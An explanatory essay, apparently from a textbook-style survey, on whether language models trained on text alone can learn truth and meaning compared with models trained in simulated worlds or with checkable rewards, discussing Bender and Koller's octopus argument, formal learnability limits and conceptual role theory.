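| DeepMind's 3D rooms (2017) | Images and an instruction | Reward | Instruction templates |
| TextWorld | Descriptions of rooms and objects | Reward | Templates |
| PIGLeT | Object attributes, then sentences about actions | Labels | Ordinary text and 500 paired examples |
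| Toshniwal's Alchemy models | Instructions for mixing liquids | Labels and measurement | Ordinary text and Alchemy's instructions |
| Probes of BART and T5 | Ordinary text, then texts about a simulated world | Measurement | Ordinary text and the simulated world's texts |
| Othello-GPT | Lists of moves | Measurement | Move notation only |
| GlobeBench | A history of actions and replies | Measurement | The model's earlier training, mostly on text |
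| Text-only training | Writing by many people | None, as there is no record | The same people |

When the training labels come from a simulator's record of the world's state, an answer is correct if it matches that record. In text-only training, the model learns to predict the next word the writer used, even if the writer was wrong.

### Ten people and a key

An invented example shows how much this matters. Someone moves a key from a box to a drawer, and ten people then write down where it is. Seven of them missed the move and write "The key is in the box." The other three write "The key is in the drawer." A model trains on these ten sentences. Its error on each one is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Its average error, or loss, is

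L = −0.7 ln q(box) − 0.3 ln q(drawer)

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of speakers, 0.7 and 0.3. If the model trained on the simulator's record instead, the correct word would be "drawer" every time and the loss would be −ln q(drawer).

| Model's probabilities | Loss on what people wrote | Loss on the true state |
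|---|---|---|
| 0.70 box, 0.30 drawer | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 box, 0.99 drawer | 3.23 | 0.01 |

Training on text alone would therefore push a model that is almost certain of the truth towards the mistake common in the text, and training on the record of the world's state would push it back. Both kinds of training measure error in the same way, but they take the correct answer from different sources.

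*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) generalizes this point. Training on text includes no check of whether a sentence is true, so for a given set of texts and a given prompt, the model's most likely sentence is the same whatever the facts are, and can therefore be false. Removing every false sentence from the training text would not solve the problem, because models write sentences that were not in it, and a new sentence can resemble a true one and still be false.

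The result rules out only a guarantee of being right. Facts still influence what people write. For example, if the key had never moved, all ten people would have written "box". A network trained on bAbI's true answers also has no guarantee of being right about a new story.

### Working out who is reliable

A text-only model may still represent where the key is if the text shows which writers are reliable. Suppose each of the ten writers also says whether they were in the room when the key moved. A model that uses this information can predict "box" for the seven who were out and "drawer" for the three who stayed, which lowers its loss from 0.61 to nearly zero. Across many such stories with different objects and places, a dependable way to make these predictions is to track both the object's true location and what each writer last saw, as the Sally-Anne stories require.

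Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied this effect in very small transformers. Each training example stated two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one person. Either both were correct or both were filled in at random. A model that recognised the first fact as false could avoid betting heavily on the correct answer to the second. If ρ is the share of accurate examples and there are very many possible answers, recognising which kind of example it is saves

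−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

nats, which is greatest when half the examples are accurate. The networks first memorised the facts. Later in training, their activations began to separate true contexts from false ones along a single direction, although nobody had labelled anything as true.

For this to happen with real text, false statements have to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked a collection of labelled news articles and found that two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels describe how an article presents an event. If an article accurately reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation is also marked "certainly false", so the figure is weak evidence that unreliable statements occur together.

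The toy world is also easier than the story of the key. Its false answers are random, so the true answer is always the most common single answer, and "truth" in these experiments means only that. This definition would fail if seven people all made the same mistake.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested a case in which the false answers are consistent. They invented arithmetic operators with two readings, one of which they called true. If an operator's true reading is addition and its false reading is subtraction, a writer who uses the true reading combines 3 and 2 to get 5, while one who uses the false reading gets 1. In one set of training data, two writers were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each writer was right about a different group of operators. A probe was much better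 at predicting whether a model was about to answer truthfully when the model had been trained on the first set. A model can learn to recognise reliable sources, but only if those sources have something in common.

Even then, the equations don't show which pair of writers is reliable, because both pairs are equally common and equally consistent. The researchers' labels decide which pair is right. A small amount of such labelling may have a large effect. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, its share of truthful answers to other questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. This suggests that the model already distinguished true text from false text and only had to learn which to produce, although some of the gain may come from simpler habits, such as answering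 "no", which is often right for these questions.

### The octopus and the coconut

Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than unreliable writers, and that a model could not learn what "key" means even if every sentence were true. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best-known version of this argument. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols,

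M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. A speaker who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to an actual window. Text-only training supplies members of E and never a member of I, so Bender and Koller conclude that it gives a model nothing from which to learn M.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can still reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because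 it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. They expect such a model to fail when asked to run one. Some tasks in *GlobeBench* similarly require a model to predict what code will return, and GPT-6 Astra solved about half of all the benchmark's tasks. This result does not clearly refute their prediction, because public code and documentation often include outputs, and developers also train models on records of software running. Bender and Koller accept that such additions can teach some meaning, as can unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result.

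It is harder to say what would count against them. They note that if machine translation learned from two unpaired collections of text became as good as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it could also be taken to show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic who always chooses the second interpretation is making a claim about what "understanding" means, which no test score can settle.

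By their definition, a simulator supplies only part of what text alone lacks. Its record gives "the key is in the box" something outside language to describe. This covers what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls linguistic meaning, the stable meaning of an expression across contexts. The paper distinguishes this from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Speaker meaning is missing when TextWorld prints a sentence from a template, because nobody is trying to communicate anything to the player.

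### What can be learned from true assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, used mathematics in place of the octopus thought experiment. They started from unit tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3" may follow it with a line asserting that x equals 3, and a learner that sees many such lines could work out what "=" does. They gave an ideal learner an *oracle* that truthfully answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is far more help than any real text would provide. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that lets a separate program, without the oracle, always tell whether two of them have the same value in any context.

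If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed. To represent "2+2", it goes through a fixed list of all possible strings and asks the oracle whether each one equals "2+2". It stops at the first match, perhaps "4", and stores that string's position in the list. It stores the same position for any other expression equal to 4.

This fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small Python programs that share a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether leq() equals True for various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite or 1,001, and these give different answers once n reaches 1,001. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some value of M fits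 all the answers but makes the learner's representation wrong.

This result concerns a specially built family of programs, and Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language. In their framework, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" cannot refer to different dogs depending on where the speaker is. They expect such complications to make learning harder. But their standard allows no errors and requires success for every n. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time.

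The theorem also implies a different limit on learning from the one in the octopus story. A learner that could run the programs but not read M would get the same string of yeses, so running them would not help. A simulator would help only if the training included its record of M. The learner lacks access to a hidden part of the world state, as does a player in front of a closed box.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

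Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. They reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which nobody has ever made. Even "postage stamp" could apply to stamps of clear glass, or to a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters, because these would share a role in a system of paying, posting and delivering. On this view, people leave traces of the relations between concepts whenever they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring those relations from text to working out gravity from the movements of the moon.

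They don't claim that text supplies everything. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and it matters more for some words than for others. The octopus, for example, would know a good deal about coconuts but still be unable to pick one out.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that relations alone are not enough to determine meaning. The word "and" should be the easiest case because its role is a simple rule: "A and B" is true only if both A and B are true. But an electrical switch that passes current only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern, and its output isn't about anything. They mainly argue that a speaker's intentions settle whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They hold that language models have no such intentions, so readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant traced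 a sentence in the sand. This standard would be hard for simulated agents to meet as well. The 2017 agent walked up to the striped ladder because doing so had earned it rewards, and it is far from clear that it intended to refer to a ladder.

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether GPT-3 could connect a whole set of words to a small world after a few examples. For compass directions, the world was a grid of zeros with a single 1, typed out as text. The prompt gave examples of directions such as north, east and northeast, and the model then had to name positions such as south or west. For colours, the prompt gave numerical codes with their names, mostly for shades near red, and the model had to name colours elsewhere in the range.

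GPT-3 might have met such grids and colour codes in its training text, so the researchers also rotated the worlds. Someone who is lost in a wood and wrongly told that east is north will still conclude that west is south, because the relation between the two words has not changed. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. The percentages of words that GPT-3 got right on its first answer were:

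| Words | Original world | Rotated | Scrambled | Random choice among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and similar | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

Rotation made almost no difference but scrambling made a large one, so the model was using relations it had learned from text. But most of its answers were wrong, and colours were scored generously, with "red" accepted for "deep tuscan red". The worlds were also made of text, so the test did not use real colours. The result suggests that a model can learn how concepts are arranged from text and use a few examples to connect that arrangement to a world. GPT-2, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, did little better than picking a direction word at random.

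The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a result from the same period that shows the effects of next-word training more clearly. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% of the time when it was unlikely, even though the decoding rule was the same. Models that reason at length do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

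### What a simulator leaves out

The simulated worlds that make answers easy to check are also very small. bAbI uses about 150 words, and the 2017 agent learned 59 in its first experiment. Bender and Koller cite bAbI as the kind of task that can help a field get started but whose language need not resemble anything people say. Words also mean less in these worlds. In TextWorld, a key opens whatever has the same adjective in its name, but nobody can copy the key or leave it with a neighbour. By Piantadosi and Hill's standard, an agent that learns "key" there knows precisely what the word refers to but has hardly any concept of a key.

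Statements about a simulated world are usually either true or false, but many ordinary statements are neither until someone settles what they mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, which is tall for his age but short for a human being. A designer who wanted to add "tall" to a text game would have to choose a comparison group and a cut-off, and the model would learn those choices.

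Other facts are disputed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a public health agency and a conspiracy website that disagree about Covid vaccines, and they define the truth as whatever most experts in the field agree on. The correct answer to such a question itself depends on what people say, so a reader has to weigh the sources. A simulator with a complete record gives a model no practice at weighing sources unless someone builds that in.

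The characters in these simulated worlds have very little reason to say anything, true or false. People in bAbI go to the kitchen because they are hungry, and even Sally is mistaken rather than lying. In the example of the key, one of the seven might have written "box" to keep the others away from the drawer. A researcher could program a liar, but would also have to program what the liar wants, who is likely to be fooled and what happens when they find out. Novels, letters and court reports contain many examples of lies, with their motives and consequences.

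Ordinary text has gaps because people write about what they find worth mentioning. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It almost always predicted a possible next turn, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained many impossible streets. In the same study, a model trained on random Othello games passed tests of whether its predictions fitted one consistent board, but a model trained on championship games failed. Good players, like taxi drivers, avoid most possible situations, but a simulator can generate as many bad moves and pointless detours as an experimenter wants.

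### Why the contrast has blurred

The octopus had only the cable to learn from, but few leading models are now so limited. Many read images as well as text and act through software tools. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback on its use of the word "delete". The same book adds that most of this feedback reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the model permanently only if developers use it in later training. Images may also help less than expected, since models that read them have had trouble with basic relations such as "left of" and "under".

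Developers use such feedback in training. In reinforcement learning with checkable outcomes, a model gets a task whose result a program can test, such as repairing faulty code. The model earns a reward if the result passes, just as an agent in a text game earns one for picking up the right object. If the task is to fetch the key, an agent that goes to the box earns nothing, no matter how many people have written "box".

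Next-word prediction can provide the same kind of correction when a machine produced the text, because a recording of a real terminal contains what the computer did rather than what somebody believed about it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained its models in three stages to predict what software would show next. They learned first from many recorded interactions, then from examples of reasoning about the next result, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards from fixed rules and a scoring guide. One exercise describes a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space. When a user installs a large program, the download should finish, the unpacking should fail, and a later check should show a full disk.

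The Qwen Team then used its model as a practice environment for other agents, and reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone. One advantage was that it could create difficulties on purpose, such as search results with part of the answer missing. But these agents learned from a predicted world, including any mistakes in the predictions.

### What still separates them

Only some of what people write about can be checked. A test suite can show that a program works, but no program can establish what was in a particular drawer last Tuesday if nobody recorded it. For such questions, a model still depends on what people say and on recognising which sources are reliable. That can work well, and text-only models do represent parts of the worlds they read about, but their training gives no signal when a whole community of writers is wrong.

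A checker also usually grades only the final result, not how the model reached it. Code can pass its tests for the wrong reason, just as the Patrol script finished every ALFWorld household task by searching the usual places. With a full record of the world state, a researcher can check what a model reports after each event, including facts that don't affect the reward. A test suite doesn't provide such a record, and ordinary text gives the researcher even less to check against.

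It is also unclear whether acting changes what a model understands by its words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, reports no known test of whether practice with tools alters the representations a model learned from text. An agent that has deleted thousands of files is probably better at managing files, but a higher success rate doesn't show whether it understands "delete" better than it did after reading about deletion.
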